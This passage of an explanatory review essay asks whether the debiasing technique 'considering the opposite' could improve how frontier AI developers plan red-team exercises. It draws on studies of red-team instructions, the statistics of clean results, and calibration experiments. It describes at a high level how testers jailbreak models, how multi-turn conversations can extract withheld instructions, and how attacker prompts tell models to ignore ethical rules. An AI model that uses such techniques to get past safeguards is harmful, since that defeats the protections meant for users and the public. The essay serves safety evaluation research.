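# Considering the Opposite as a Debiasing Method for Red-Team Framing of Frontier AI Models

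## What are red-team framing, overconfidence and considering the opposite?

Red-teaming is the practice of deliberately probing a system for failures or harmful behaviour, as an adversary or critic would. Companies that build frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models, red-team them before release to find out whether a user could get help with, for example, a cyberattack or a biological weapon. Before testing starts, someone has to decide what the testers will look for, whom they will imitate, and what the company will conclude if they find nothing. These decisions are judgements under uncertainty, and psychologists have long found that people tend to be overconfident in such judgements, meaning surer than they should be. One easy remedy from that research is to have people consider the opposite, which means asking them for reasons their judgement could be wrong.

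It is not yet known whether considering the opposite would improve red-team planning. No published study seems to have compared exercises designed by planners who were asked to consider the opposite with exercises designed by planners who were not. The evidence is largely indirect and comes from experiments on the technique with other kinds of judgement, studies of company founders and risk experts, tests of red-team instructions, and research on AI models. Each addresses part of the question, but its findings have to be extrapolated from the people or systems studied to the people who plan red-team exercises.

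### Who red-teams a frontier model

The term "red teaming" comes from American military war games, where a "blue team" faced an enemy "red team", and AI developers adopted it from cybersecurity, according to CSET (2025), a policy research centre at Georgetown University. In a typical AI exercise, testers learn what the model is not supposed to do, then prompt it repeatedly with different strategies to see whether they can make it do that. The Frontier Model Forum's *What is Red Teaming?*, an industry document, defines red teaming more broadly, to include finding flaws in the data and infrastructure around a model as well as in its outputs. Participants in a December 2024 CSET workshop acknowledged that the field had no best practices.

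Developers also use the word "red-teaming" for two different tests. In some exercises, testers try to get past a model's safeguards, and if they fail, the safeguards held. In others, called capability elicitation, the developer removes the safeguards and testers find out whether the model has enough knowledge to be dangerous. If it doesn't, there was little for the safeguards to prevent.

AI developers do most of their red-teaming themselves. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, ran most of its evaluations of Claude Mythos 5.1 in-house, according to its *System Card* (2026), the safety document released with the model in September. Anthropic also uses crowd workers for adversarial testing and panels of outside specialists. Other developers hire contractors. Amazon (2025) hired Deloitte to test its Nova models for biological risks and a smaller firm, Nemesys Insights, to test them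 for radiological and nuclear risks.

Independent evaluators work under varying terms. Under an unpaid agreement, METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI models can do, assessed the successor model, Mythos 5.2, before its release. The assessment covered the model's ability to do AI research, not biology. METR drafted the summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR signed off on the final text.

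Governments also test frontier models. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has voluntary agreements with the UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, and says the results include joint red-teaming of its safeguards against biological misuse. Such access depends on consent. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the British institute until American officials had checked them. *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (Stan, 2026) reports that Britain announced a reversal the following month. Outside testers may bring their own ideas about what to test, but the developer still largely determines which version of the model they see and how much they learn about it, and the developer acts on their findings.

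### Five decisions before the probing starts

Red-team framing is the set of choices a developer makes before testing begins: which harms to look for, which attacker to imitate, what instructions and resources to give the testers, and what result to count as reassuring. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, use "framing effect" more narrowly, for the influence of the instructions on what an exercise finds. They reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods, 190 of them automated, and found that the instructions differed along thirteen dimensions. They describe the range of risks an exercise covers as "a design decision rather than a discovery".

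The harms and the attacker together make up the threat model, a stated account of who might use the system to cause which harm, and how. In a guide to red-teaming tools, CSET compares the developer to a bank that hires people to break into its own vault. A bank that fears cat burglars will give the team lockpicks and rope, while a bank that fears a smooth talker will give them personnel files. If the bank has planned for the wrong kind of thief, the team will fail to open the vault and the bank will be falsely reassured.

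Choosing which harms to test means guessing where the danger lies. According to the Frontier Model Forum, OpenAI started its 2022 work on GPT-4 from a hypothesis about which areas were riskiest, and recruited 41 outside researchers and professionals with experience in those areas. Microsoft's work with the same model suggests that a list of expected risks can be incomplete. More than 20 Microsoft specialists first explored the raw model with an open brief. More than 50 then tested the Bing chat product, starting from the risks found in the first round, and still found new ones. The first round may not have overlooked all of these, because the product differed from the raw model and may have introduced some of them.

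The same model can seem dangerous or not depending only on which attacker the testers imagine. In its chemical and biological testing, Anthropic considers a person with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, who wants to produce a known weapon. It separately considers a well-resourced team that wants a novel weapon but lacks the rare specialist who could design it. As a precaution, Anthropic treats Mythos 5.1 as able to give the first attacker significant help, but it concluded that the model could not replace the specialist.

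Red-team instructions range from a single line to several hundred words. Feffer and colleagues cite one exercise in which testers were told to "make the AI behave badly", and others whose organisers set out categories of harm with criteria for each. Anthropic's expert testers developed catastrophic scenarios with the model's help and scored them on fixed scales. The helpfulness scale ran from 0, for nothing beyond textbooks or a simple web search, to 4, for rare insights of the kind a world-leading expert could provide. A separate scale from 0 to 3 measured whether the plan would work.

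Resources are the testers' time, tools and skill, and the version of the model they are given. The engagements that Feffer and colleagues reviewed lasted from thirty minutes to two weeks. Over six months in 2023, Anthropic spent more than 150 hours with biosecurity experts and taught them to jailbreak its models, which means getting around the safeguards with clever prompts. For Mythos 5.1, the testers generally had web search and research tools and used an earlier version without the safeguards, because a model that refuses to answer can look less capable than it is.

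Red-teaming can prove that a weakness exists, as CSET points out, but it cannot prove that none does. Suppose testers make 300 independent attempts of one kind and all of them fail. If each attempt had a 1% chance of success, all 300 would still fail about one time in twenty (0.99 to the power of 300 is roughly 0.05), and a real attacker would need about a hundred tries on average to succeed. The developer also learns nothing from the 300 failures about attempts of a different kind.

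Somebody therefore has to choose a standard, and the choice matters. The biology experts gave Mythos 5.1 a median score of 2 out of 4 for helpfulness, and no expert in any field gave it a 4. Anthropic concluded from this and other evidence that the model fell short of the company's threshold for novel weapons, though it held the judgement "with some uncertainty". A company with a stricter standard might have been alarmed by another part of the same testing, in which teams of biologists used the model to plan a defence against an engineered crop disease. The graders could not reliably tell the generalists' plans from those of the plant disease specialists, and seven of nine participants thought the task impossible without the model.

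Anthropic states numerical bars for some automated tests. For example, it counts a score above 0.80 on two long virology tasks as notable, and Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87. But the overall verdict on novel weapons has no such bar. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the newer model had not crossed the threshold, but complained that it was unclear what higher score would have crossed it.

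For example, a developer about to release a new model might plan a two-week exercise on biological misuse. Six outside biologists would each play a lone attacker with an undergraduate degree, using the model through the ordinary chat window with its safeguards on. The company would call the result clean if none of them obtained a usable protocol. The head of safety, who wrote the plan, expects them all to fail.

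### Calibration and three kinds of overconfidence

Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the share of judgements that prove correct. A forecaster who makes 100 predictions at 90% confidence is well calibrated if 90 come true, and overconfident by 30 percentage points if only 60 do.

Calibration is a property of many judgements taken together, and even an attentive head of safety would get few chances to learn whether they were right 90% of the time when they said "90% sure". A developer releases only a handful of major models a year, and some failures of testing will never come to light.

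*The Trouble With Overconfidence* (Moore and Healy, 2008) distinguishes three errors that researchers had been studying under one name. One of them, overestimation, is thinking one's own performance or chance of success is better than it is. The paper's example is a student who believes he got five answers right on a ten-question quiz when he got only three. A head of safety makes the same mistake by saying "our safeguards will hold" when a patient attacker would get through.

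Overplacement is overrating oneself relative to others. In a red-team setting, the most obvious example is the claim "Our testing is better than our rivals'." That claim could be true of a company whose testing is poor, if everyone else's is worse, so a company can overestimate its testing without overplacing it. Companies also publish little about how they test, so the head of safety has weak grounds for any comparison.

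Overprecision is being too sure that one's belief or estimate is accurate. Researchers typically ask people to estimate a number, such as the length of the Nile, and to give a range that they are 90% sure contains it. Moore and Healy report that such ranges contain the right answer less than half the time. In our example, the head of safety says "we are 95% sure nothing was missed". This is not an ideal measure of overprecision because it is a yes-or-no claim. Moore and Healy note that overprecision and overestimation cannot be separated on such claims, since being too sure that one is right also means overestimating one's performance. It would be cleaner to ask the head of safety how many serious routes to misuse remain, with a range around the estimate.

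The distinction matters because the errors do not rise and fall together. Moore and Healy start from the idea that people have imperfect information about how they did on a task and even worse information about how others did. A sensible person fills the gap with prior expectations. In their model the estimate of one's own score is

α × (score expected beforehand) + (1 − α) × (impression of how it went),

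where α lies between 0 and 1 and grows as the impression becomes less reliable. Take a ten-question quiz on which everybody expected to score 5 and everybody in fact scored 2. If α is 0.5 for oneself and 0.8 for others (the figures are only for illustration), an average participant will guess 3.5 for their own score and 4.4 for everyone else's. That person has overestimated their score and also wrongly believes they did worse than the rest. On an easy quiz both errors reverse. Overprecision appears to be more persistent than either.

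Blocking every route to biological misuse is surely hard. If the theory applied here, we would expect the head of safety to overestimate the company's safeguards but, if anything, to doubt that they are better than competitors'. We would not rely heavily on this prediction, because the theory describes people who have just finished a task, while the head of safety is still planning one. Companies also have commercial reasons to say that they lead the field, whatever their staff believe. Still, the theory suggests that a remedy for one kind of overconfidence may not work on the others.

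### The illusion of control and the instruction to consider the opposite

The illusion of control is overestimating how much one's actions determine an outcome. Moore and Healy class it as a form of overestimation and note that it is most likely when people have little control.

Our head of safety can choose the biologists, word the brief and tighten the safeguards until the day of release. But whether anyone misuses the model afterwards will also depend on who tries, what they already know and what other tools they have. The illusion is to think that controlling the exercise means controlling those things too. It would be just as mistaken to conclude that the safeguards make no difference.

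Considering the opposite is a form of debiasing, which means any procedure meant to reduce a systematic error in judgement. After reaching a judgement, but before acting on it, a person writes down why it could be wrong and what evidence would point the other way. The rationale is that people seek, read and weigh evidence in ways that favour what they already believe, which psychologists call confirmation bias, so contrary reasons may not occur to them unless somebody asks for them. Psychologists have tested versions of this instruction since the 1980s.

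A company that red-teams its models is already considering the opposite in one sense, since a red team's purpose is to look for bad news. But the six biologists attack the model within a plan that somebody else wrote. To consider the opposite, the head of safety would have to question the plan by supposing that the exercise finds nothing dangerous but the model is dangerous anyway, and then explaining how that could be. One explanation might be that a real attacker has a year, rather than the two weeks the biologists had.

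## Does the framing of a red-team exercise change what it finds?

Questioning a red-team plan is worthwhile only if a different plan would have produced different findings. Reasonable evidence suggests that it would. However, the main experiment used AI models as the attackers and measured how often attacks succeeded, which is a poor guide to how much of the real danger an exercise has covered. Framing also determines what a developer can conclude when the testers find nothing, and no experiment is needed to show this.

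### Early signs from real exercises

*Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) compared six exercises, including early ones on GPT-4, Bing Chat and two versions of Claude, and surveyed 104 research papers. It described a trade-off in how organisers write instructions. Specific instructions steer testers towards the problems the organiser already expects. Vague instructions avoid that bias but may produce findings that have little to do with how people use the model.

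A broad brief did not always lead testers to cover many kinds of harm, though many organisers chose one for that reason. In one Anthropic exercise, some crowd workers with limited time kept returning to the same kind of harm because it was easy to elicit from the model. Crowd workers typically spent 30 to 50 minutes on a task, so harms that take longer to elicit may have gone untested. Specialists who had months looked at different risks, and in more depth.

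These cases suggest that the set-up of an exercise shapes its findings, but they don't isolate the effect of the instructions, because the specialists also had more skill, more time and sometimes a version of the model without safeguards.

### An experiment with 45 sets of instructions

In 2026, Feffer and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of framing. In the exercises they reviewed, instructions for people usually stated a goal and often added limits, such as a ban on destructive actions. Instructions for AI attackers commonly assigned a role and told the attacker to ignore ethical rules. The researchers concluded that the instructions for two exercises aimed at the same harm in the same system could have almost nothing in common.

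The experiment used five real sets of instructions for human testers, from Anthropic, Meta, the Korean university KAIST, the AI security company Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute. They ranged from 73 to 373 words. A small open model, GLM-4.7-Flash, rewrote each set in nine versions, making 45 in total. The versions asked for one of three kinds of harm (to people's autonomy, to their bodies or property, or to their mental health) at one of three levels of specificity. For physical harm, the least specific version named only "physical harm", the next named loss of life, and the most specific added the example of making the poison ricin at home.

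The same small model then followed each set of instructions to write 100 attack prompts. These prompts did not work as first written, so the researchers refined them with PAIR, a published procedure in which an attacking model repeatedly revises its prompt based on the target's answers. They ran 22,500 attacks on five open-weight models, and 20,812 produced a usable response. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash scored every response from 1 to 10. The attack success rate is the share of attempts that scored 6 or more.

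The table gives the attack success rates for all five targets together.

| Instructions | Autonomy harm | Physical harm | Psychological harm | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low specificity | 19.2% | 14.6% | 20.7% | 18.3% |
| Medium specificity | 18.9% | 13.1% | 16.0% | 16.1% |
| High specificity | 15.3% | 12.5% | 22.7% | 17.3% |
| Short | 16.9% | 10.9% | 24.3% | 18.0% |
| Medium length | 15.9% | 13.3% | 15.1% | 14.9% |
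| Long | 19.9% | 15.7% | 23.2% | 19.2% |
| With examples | 25.3% | 18.4% | 20.7% | 21.7% |
| Without examples | 12.9% | 10.4% | 19.1% | 14.4% |
| With definitions of harm | 15.8% | 13.8% | 15.5% | 15.1% |
| Without definitions of harm | 19.2% | 13.3% | 22.6% | 18.7% |

The largest overall gap was between instructions with and without examples. The researchers suggest that an example gives the attacker a pattern to imitate, while a formal definition of harm may trigger refusals. Medium-length instructions did worse than short or long ones. Long instructions had the highest raw rate, but short ones did best after the analysis adjusted for other differences.

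The effect of more specific instructions depended on the type of harm and the target model. Attacks involving autonomy and physical harm succeeded less often as the instructions became more specific, but for psychological harm the most specific instructions worked best. Against GLM-5.2, a heavily guarded model, 13.9% of attacks succeeded when the instructions mentioned only physical harm, compared with about 5% when they mentioned loss of life or ricin. The researchers attribute this to naming a lethal harm, which triggers refusals that a broad request can avoid. Against an older Mistral model, the success rate for attacks involving autonomy fell from 23.8% to 9.7% as the instructions became more specific, perhaps because the attacker had fewer directions to explore.

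### How much did the instructions matter?

Feffer and colleagues compared how much the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) changed with the kind of harm and with the target model. A typical change of target multiplied the odds by about 1.31, and a typical change in the kind of harm multiplied them by about 1.24. Starting from a success rate of 17%, those changes would raise it to about 21% and 20%, respectively. On these figures, the kind of harm affected success nearly as much as the choice of model.

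That comparison depends heavily on which models are included. When the researchers added a proprietary frontier model, which resisted attacks much better than the other five, the variation between targets grew about fortyfold. A typical change of target then multiplied the odds by about 5.7, so a factor of 1.24 is small by comparison.

A frontier developer usually has one model to test, however, so it is more useful to know whether different instructions would change the findings on that model. In 4,153 attacks on the frontier model alone, definitions of harm made a fairly clear difference (p = 0.006, where p is the probability of a difference at least this large if the property had no effect). Specificity (p = 0.047) and examples (p = 0.049) fell just below the conventional threshold of 0.05, and neither would remain significant after a strict correction for four tests. Length had no detectable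 effect (p = 0.33). The evidence for frontier models is therefore much weaker than the evidence for the headline result.

Another reason for caution is that the attackers were AI models following instructions written for people. A biologist might respond quite differently to a long brief or a list of examples, and can also ask the organiser what the brief means.

The researchers also assigned only the kind of harm and the specificity. They recorded length, examples and definitions afterwards, and the examples and definitions came with the templates. Only two of the five templates had examples, so the apparent effect of examples is really a difference between those two templates and the other three, which also differed in subject, tone and rules. The same is true of definitions. When the researchers repeated the experiment with a frontier model as the attacker and adjusted for differences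 between templates, neither effect was clearly distinguishable from chance (p = 0.083 for examples and 0.18 for definitions), though both were without the adjustment. The effects of specificity and length held up in that test. A planner should probably not add examples or delete definitions based on this experiment.

The four properties of the instructions together explained only 6.2% of the variation in whether an attack succeeded. Adding the target, the kind of harm and the template raised this to 10.1%. The instructions can still matter despite these low figures, because a single attack succeeds or fails partly by luck, and a shift in success rate from 14% to 22% is hard to see in one attempt but important over thousands. The figures do suggest that better wording will not make the outcome of any particular attack predictable.

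The most serious problem is that a higher attack success rate may not mean a better exercise. Someone who wanted as many successes as possible against GLM-5.2 would leave ricin out of the instructions. A developer worried about poisons would include it, because a refusal would be informative and a single success could be grave. Under the judge's threshold, a mild success counts the same as a serious one. The crowd workers who kept returning to an easy harm would also have had a high success rate, but the organiser would have learned little about anything else. Feffer and colleagues treat the rate as a rough indicator of where instructions change results. Their experiment shows that framing affects what an exercise finds, but not which framing would find the most important problems.

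### What a clean result supports

The earlier calculation for 300 failed attempts extends to any number of independent ones. If all *n* fail, the highest success rate *p* that remains plausible at 95% confidence is the one for which (1 − *p*)ⁿ equals 5%:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3/*n* when *n* is large.

Kaur (2026) finds in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that a developer needs 299 clean trials to rule out a 1% rate with 95% confidence, about 3,000 to rule out a rate of one in 1,000, and about 30,000 to rule out one in 10,000.

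The 1% bound requires independent attempts, which is a hard condition to meet. If the six biologists in the earlier example make 50 attempts each and every attempt is independent, the exercise has 300 trials and the bound applies. But a biologist who has settled on a strategy may spend two weeks trying variations of it. In the extreme case, each person's 50 attempts succeed or fail together, and the exercise has only six independent trials. The formula then gives a bound of 39%, so six failures would be compatible with more than a third of similar biologists succeeding. The correct bound will be somewhere between 1% and 39%, and the head of safety cannot work out where from the number of attempts alone.

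What counts as an attempt also matters. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) tested models by repeating the same prompts many times without changing any settings. Every model failed some of the time. Even with the randomness setting at zero, about 5.5% of responses were failures, yet estimates based on only a few tries were close to zero. A tester who crosses a prompt off the list after one refusal would miss such failures.

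The larger limitation is that failures of one kind of attempt are not evidence about other kinds. Kaur explains that the same model can have different harm rates depending on how the testers try to draw out the harm, how someone scores the answers, which threat model the exercise uses and how the organiser selects the attempts. The biologists' failures are evidence only about people with similar training who work through the chat window for up to two weeks. Repeating the exercise ten times would tighten the bound, but it would still apply only to attempts of this kind.

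Kaur also gives a way to judge how much a clean result should reassure anyone. Let *q*₁ be the probability that the exercise draws out harm if the model is dangerous, and *q*₀ the probability that it does so if the model is acceptably safe. After a clean result,

new odds that the model is dangerous = old odds × (1 − *q*₁) / (1 − *q*₀).

In one of Kaur's illustrations, a red team would succeed against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones. If that team fails, the odds that the model is dangerous fall by a factor of nine. Getting as much evidence from a fixed list of prompts would take about 4,400 harmless answers, if a dangerous model produces harm once in 1,000 prompts and a safe one half as often. A second team might also succeed against 90% of dangerous models, but against 85% of safe ones, so its failure would reduce the odds by only a third. Kaur therefore regards attack success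 rate as the wrong measure of an exercise's value.

For the head of safety, *q*₁ is the difficult number. Suppose they think there is a 20% chance that the model is dangerous, and suppose for simplicity that a safe model would never yield a usable protocol. If they believe the six biologists would catch a dangerous model 90% of the time, a clean result lowers the 20% to about 2%. If the biologists would really catch it only 30% of the time, the result should lower it only to about 15%. Overestimating the plan therefore makes the head of safety too confident that the model is safe, and a clean result would not reveal the mistake.

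In Kaur's analysis, clean results can be strong evidence when harm is fairly common. A run of 520 clean answers reduces the odds that a model's harm rate is 1% rather than 0.5% by a factor of about 14. The same method fails for very rare harms. If the rate to rule out is below about one in 70,000, even 100,000 clean answers would not halve the odds of that rate relative to one half as high. Kaur does not claim that biological or chemical misuse is that rare, since nobody has good measurements, but argues that developers would need other kinds of evidence if it were. One option is an exercise that better distinguishes more harmful models from less harmful ones, and designing one is largely a matter of framing.

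### How practitioners frame the task

Changing the framing might add little if planners already considered a wide range of attackers and harms. The best available description of their habits is *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues, 2026), based on interviews with 22 people who create or reuse collections of prompts for red-teaming. Twenty saw the task as searching an enormous space of possible prompts for ones that work, and the other two saw it as detecting inappropriate content. Nineteen studied only single exchanges of one prompt and one answer. One of the other three had found that a model that refuses a direct request for bomb-making instructions may provide them over a longer conversation that conceals the purpose.

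Ten interviewees reused existing collections and generally adopted the definitions of harm that came with them. Some made their own choices about what to include. One concentrated on illegal activity because it seemed the most important and "most straightforward" category. None reported working with specialists from outside computer science on red-teaming, although one said that judging instructions for making poison gas requires a professional. The interviewers also noticed that interviewees often did not address who would be harmed.

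This sample represents academic research better than frontier companies, since fifteen of the interviewees were PhD students and only three worked in industry. A company that pays biosecurity experts for months of work has already avoided some of these omissions. But companies can still inherit other people's framing through the software they use. CSET reviewed 23 red-teaming tools and argues that each tool's design amounts to a built-in threat model. NVIDIA's Garak, for example, centres on attackers who use unusual formatting to make a model disregard its earlier instructions, so a team that picks it for convenience will mainly test against that kind of attacker. More than half of the tools used an AI model to score the answers, and none explicitly supported human scoring.

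Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, see such habits as departing from red-teaming's original purpose, which was to question assumptions. Before the Yom Kippur War of 1973, Israeli analysts had agreed that Arab troop movements posed no threat. After the war, Israeli intelligence set up a unit called Ipcha Mistabra, "the opposite side", to challenge prevailing views. The US Army later taught officers to do something similar at a dedicated school. They argue that AI companies now mostly look for flaws in models they have already built.

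They would keep that kind of testing and add a broader kind that covers seven stages, from the first idea for a system to its retirement. At the first stage, a red team would ask whether the problem needs AI, how adversaries might exploit the system, and what the developer must never allow it to do.

The interviews fit this criticism, at least for academic work. The companies' record is more mixed. Microsoft's first round on GPT-4, for instance, had an open brief. Majumdar and colleagues also offer an argument rather than a test, with no comparison in which broader questioning uncovered more serious problems. They acknowledge that their proposal would be hard to coordinate. A head of safety whose model is due out in a few weeks is too late to ask whether the product should use AI, but the questions about adversaries and unacceptable outcomes would still be useful and take very little effort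 to ask.

In their 2024 review, Feffer and colleagues offer a more practical version of the same idea. They advise organisers to report any significant risks they knowingly left untested, and they list questions to answer before an exercise begins. One is why the organisers gave priority to this vulnerability over others, and another is what blind spots the team might have. These come close to asking organisers how their own judgement could be wrong. The researchers left it to future work to test whether answering the questions improves the exercises.

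## How does considering the opposite reduce overconfidence, and by how much?

Considering the opposite seems to work because people who favour an answer mostly think of reasons it is right, and asking them for contrary reasons interrupts this. In the best-known experiment, listing reasons on both sides cut overconfidence from about nine percentage points to three. Asking for a single contrary reason had a smaller and less certain effect. Most participants in this research were students who answered quiz questions, predicted sports results or judged short case histories, and none planned a red-team exercise.

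### From a first hunch to too much confidence

*Reasons for Confidence* (Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, 1980) divides a judgement into two stages. People search their memory until they settle on an answer, then review what they found and decide how sure they are. They can favour one side at either stage.

Suppose the head of safety has a hunch that all six biologists will fail. The hunch brings supporting reasons to mind, such as the filter that stopped last month's attempts or the refusals in the previous exercise. Each one makes the hunch more convincing, and the head of safety never searches as hard for reasons against it. When asked how sure they are, the head of safety has many reasons for the hunch and hardly any against it. That imbalance would be good evidence if they had searched equally hard for both.

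Another possible explanation is that people sense their doubt accurately but are bad at turning it into a number. An earlier training study by Lichtenstein and Fischhoff gave this some support, because participants became better calibrated after feedback on 200 answers and improved little with further rounds, as if they had simply learned to write down lower numbers. But the improvement did not carry over to questions with different content, so Koriat and colleagues suspected that people also neglect contrary evidence. If so, writing that evidence down should help even without feedback.

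They looked for this neglect in the reasons that 62 participants wrote down and rated for strength. Over ten questions, participants gave an average of 18.3 reasons for possible answers and 13.4 against them. Participants' confidence correlated with the strength of the first reason for the answer they chose (0.66) and, less closely, with the strength of the first reason against the answer they rejected (0.39). It did not correlate with the strength of the reasons pointing the other way (0.00 and −0.02).

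If people ignore how strong contrary reasons are, it is puzzling that listing them helps. Koriat and colleagues suggest that listing them lowers confidence on all questions, while differences in confidence between questions still depend on the supporting reasons. If so, considering the opposite could make the head of safety less confident in general without showing them which of their beliefs to doubt.

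### What happens when people ignore the alternative

McKenzie (1997), in *Underweighting Alternatives and Overconfidence*, gives a mathematical version of a closely related idea. Imagine that the biologists have failed and the head of safety wants to know why. To keep things simple, suppose that there are only two possible explanations and exactly one is true: the safeguards are strong, or the testers were weak. Let *x* be how convincing the first explanation seems when considered by itself, on a scale from 0 to 1, and let *y* be the same for the second. Because the head of safety judges each separately, *x* and *y* need not add up to 1. On fairly natural assumptions, their confidence that the safeguards are strong should be

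*x* / (*x* + *y*).

McKenzie's model of what people really do adds an exponent:

*x* / (*x* + *y*)^*w*,

where *w* lies between 0 and 1 and represents how much weight they give to the alternative. If *w* is 1, they give it full weight. If *w* is 0, the denominator is 1 and they simply report *x*.

For example, let *x* be 0.8 and *y* be 0.6 (invented figures). With full weight on the alternative, the head of safety should be 57% confident that the safeguards are strong. If *w* is 0.5, they will be 68% confident, and if they ignore the alternative they will be 80% confident.

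Ignoring the alternative can also make people underconfident, because they ignore the evidence against it too. If *y* were 0.1, the right answer would be 89%, and a head of safety who said 80% would be underconfident. To find the average effect, McKenzie calculated the results for all 9,801 combinations of *x* and *y* between 0.01 and 0.99.

| Weight on the alternative (*w*) | Mean confidence | Expected proportion correct | Overconfidence |
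|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.690 | 0.690 | 0.000 |
| 0.5 | 0.700 | 0.664 | 0.037 |
| 0 | 0.747 | 0.630 | 0.118 |

The net result is overconfidence because the neglected alternative is usually stronger than the person's confidence implies. Reporting 70% is justified only if *y* is 0.3, but in the simulation *y* averages about 0.5. Other distributions of *x* and *y* changed the amount of overconfidence but not the pattern. About half of the overconfidence in the bottom row comes from inflated confidence and the other half from choosing the wrong hypothesis more often. If the model is right, considering the alternative should therefore improve people's answers as well as lower their confidence.

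McKenzie then reanalysed two experiments in which participants diagnosed two invented illnesses and the correct probabilities were known. Some participants had learned to tell the illnesses apart. Others had learned about each one separately, by comparing people who had it with healthy people. Everyone then heard that each new patient had exactly one of the two illnesses. Even so, when a patient had all four possible symptoms, those who had learned about the illnesses separately were almost 90% confident in whichever illness they were asked about.

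A small change to the question reduced participants' overconfidence. When it asked how confident they were that the patient had one illness "rather than" the other, their confidence for that patient dropped below 70%. Across all patients, their overconfidence fell from 0.209 to 0.138. Mean confidence fell by four percentage points and the expected proportion correct rose by three, though the rise could have been due to chance (p = 0.13).

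The new wording made no significant difference to participants who had learned to tell the illnesses apart, presumably because they were already considering both. They were still overconfident by 0.128 to 0.157, so neglecting alternatives cannot be the only cause of overconfidence. McKenzie notes that other researchers have traced it to unusually hard questions and to random error in people's judgements. It is not clear why considering contrary reasons would help with either.

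McKenzie argues that people tend to consider an alternative without being asked when it is simply the negation of their hypothesis, as with rain and no rain, because evidence for one is evidence against the other. They are more likely to neglect an alternative that has evidence of its own. On this view, asking the head of safety how good the testers were would be more useful than asking whether the safeguards might not be strong.

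### Measuring overconfidence and accuracy

The simplest measure of overconfidence in a set of answers is

overconfidence = mean stated probability − proportion correct.

The measure does not distinguish a person who became more cautious from one who gave better answers, so researchers often add the Brier score:

Brier score = average of (*p* − *o*)²,

where *p* is the stated probability that an answer is right, and *o* is 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower scores are better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who says 50% every time scores 0.25.

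Suppose the head of safety predicts whether the safeguards will stop each of five attacks. They are 90% sure of every prediction and get three right. The table compares this with three ways considering the opposite might change their predictions.

| | Stated confidence | Correct | Overconfidence | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original predictions | 90% on all five | 3 of 5 | 0.30 | 0.33 |
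| Less sure of everything | 70% on all five | 3 of 5 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| One wrong prediction corrected | 90% on all five | 4 of 5 | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| Less sure of the two wrong predictions | 90% on three, 60% on two | 3 of 5 | 0.18 | 0.15 |

Becoming less sure of every prediction reduces overconfidence exactly as much as correcting a mistake, but only the correction improves the head of safety's understanding of the attacks. Someone who doubts only the two predictions that warrant doubt gets the best Brier score, even though they remain more overconfident than someone who doubts everything. Selective doubt would be particularly useful to a planner, who needs to know which part of a plan to change.

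### One contrary reason or a full list

Koriat and colleagues recruited volunteers through a student newspaper at the University of Oregon. They asked the volunteers questions with two possible answers, such as whether the Sabines were part of ancient India or ancient Rome. Participants chose an answer and gave a probability between 50% and 100% that it was right.

In Experiment 1, 68 people with usable answers first answered ten questions in the ordinary way. For ten more, they had to write down every reason they could find for and against both answers before choosing. They also rated the strength of each reason and spent about three minutes on each question.

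Experiment 2 gave 200 participants a much lighter task. They answered 30 ordinary questions and then 30 more. On the second set, after choosing each answer and before stating their confidence, one group wrote the best reason supporting their choice, another wrote the best reason contradicting it, and a third wrote one of each.

The table shows results for ordinary questions first, then for questions with reasons. An asterisk marks a statistically significant change. The calibration index is the average squared gap between stated confidence and the proportion correct at each level of confidence, so zero is perfect.

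| | Exp. 1: all reasons | Exp. 2: supporting | Exp. 2: contradicting | Exp. 2: one of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People analysed | 68 | 66 | 55 | 68 |
| Proportion correct | .629 → .669 | .624 → .622 | .638 → .653 | .645 → .646 |
| Mean stated probability | .720 → .697* | .722 → .716 | .713 → .704 | .712 → .703 |
| Overconfidence | .091 → .028* | .098 → .094 | .074 → .052 | .067 → .057 |
| Calibration index | .022 → .005* | .020 → .018 | .015 → .009* | .012 → .006 |
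| Brier score | .246 → .209* | not given | not given | not given |

Listing a full set of reasons removed about two-thirds of the overconfidence in Experiment 1. The typical gap between confidence and accuracy, measured as the square root of the calibration index, fell from about 15 percentage points to 7. The researchers called the resulting calibration one of the best they had observed.

The remaining overconfidence was mostly in answers that people gave a probability of 90% or 100%. This is a problem for red-teaming, where a claim like "we are 95% sure nothing was missed" expresses similarly high confidence. If the head of safety still says 95% after considering the opposite, the experiment gives little reason to trust that figure.

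The evidence from Experiment 2 is weaker. Only the group that wrote contradicting reasons improved significantly, and only on the calibration index. Its overconfidence fell by about two percentage points, which could easily be chance. The group that wrote one reason of each kind improved by the same amount on the calibration index, from .012 to .006, but the change was not significant. The researchers compared each group with its own earlier answers rather than with the other groups, so these results don't establish that a contradicting reason works only when it stands alone.

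We can be more confident that writing supporting reasons does not help, since the group that did so hardly changed on any measure. Koriat and colleagues take this to mean that people already think of supporting reasons without being told to. The result also makes it less likely that people improved in Experiment 1 because of practice or because having more to write made them try harder.

Some people found it hard to argue against themselves. The researchers excluded 11 of the 66 people in the contradicting group because they had written only or mostly supporting reasons. The group's calibration still improved significantly when the analysis included these 11. Among people who wrote one reason of each kind, the contrary reason often only qualified the supporting one. The head of safety could do the same by writing "the filter is very reliable, though no filter is perfect", which would technically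 answer the request without considering any other way the plan might fail.

The order of the task does not seem to explain why the full list worked better. When the researchers asked another 44 people to give one reason in favour of each answer before choosing, calibration did not improve. People may need to search thoroughly for contrary reasons, although asking for too many can backfire.

### Why not just ask people to be fair?

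A company could more easily tell its planners to be objective than have them consider the opposite. *Considering the opposite* (Lord, Lepper and Preston, 1984) compared these instructions in two experiments on confirmation bias. One was about how people respond to new evidence on a social issue, and the other was about how they test their impression of someone's personality.

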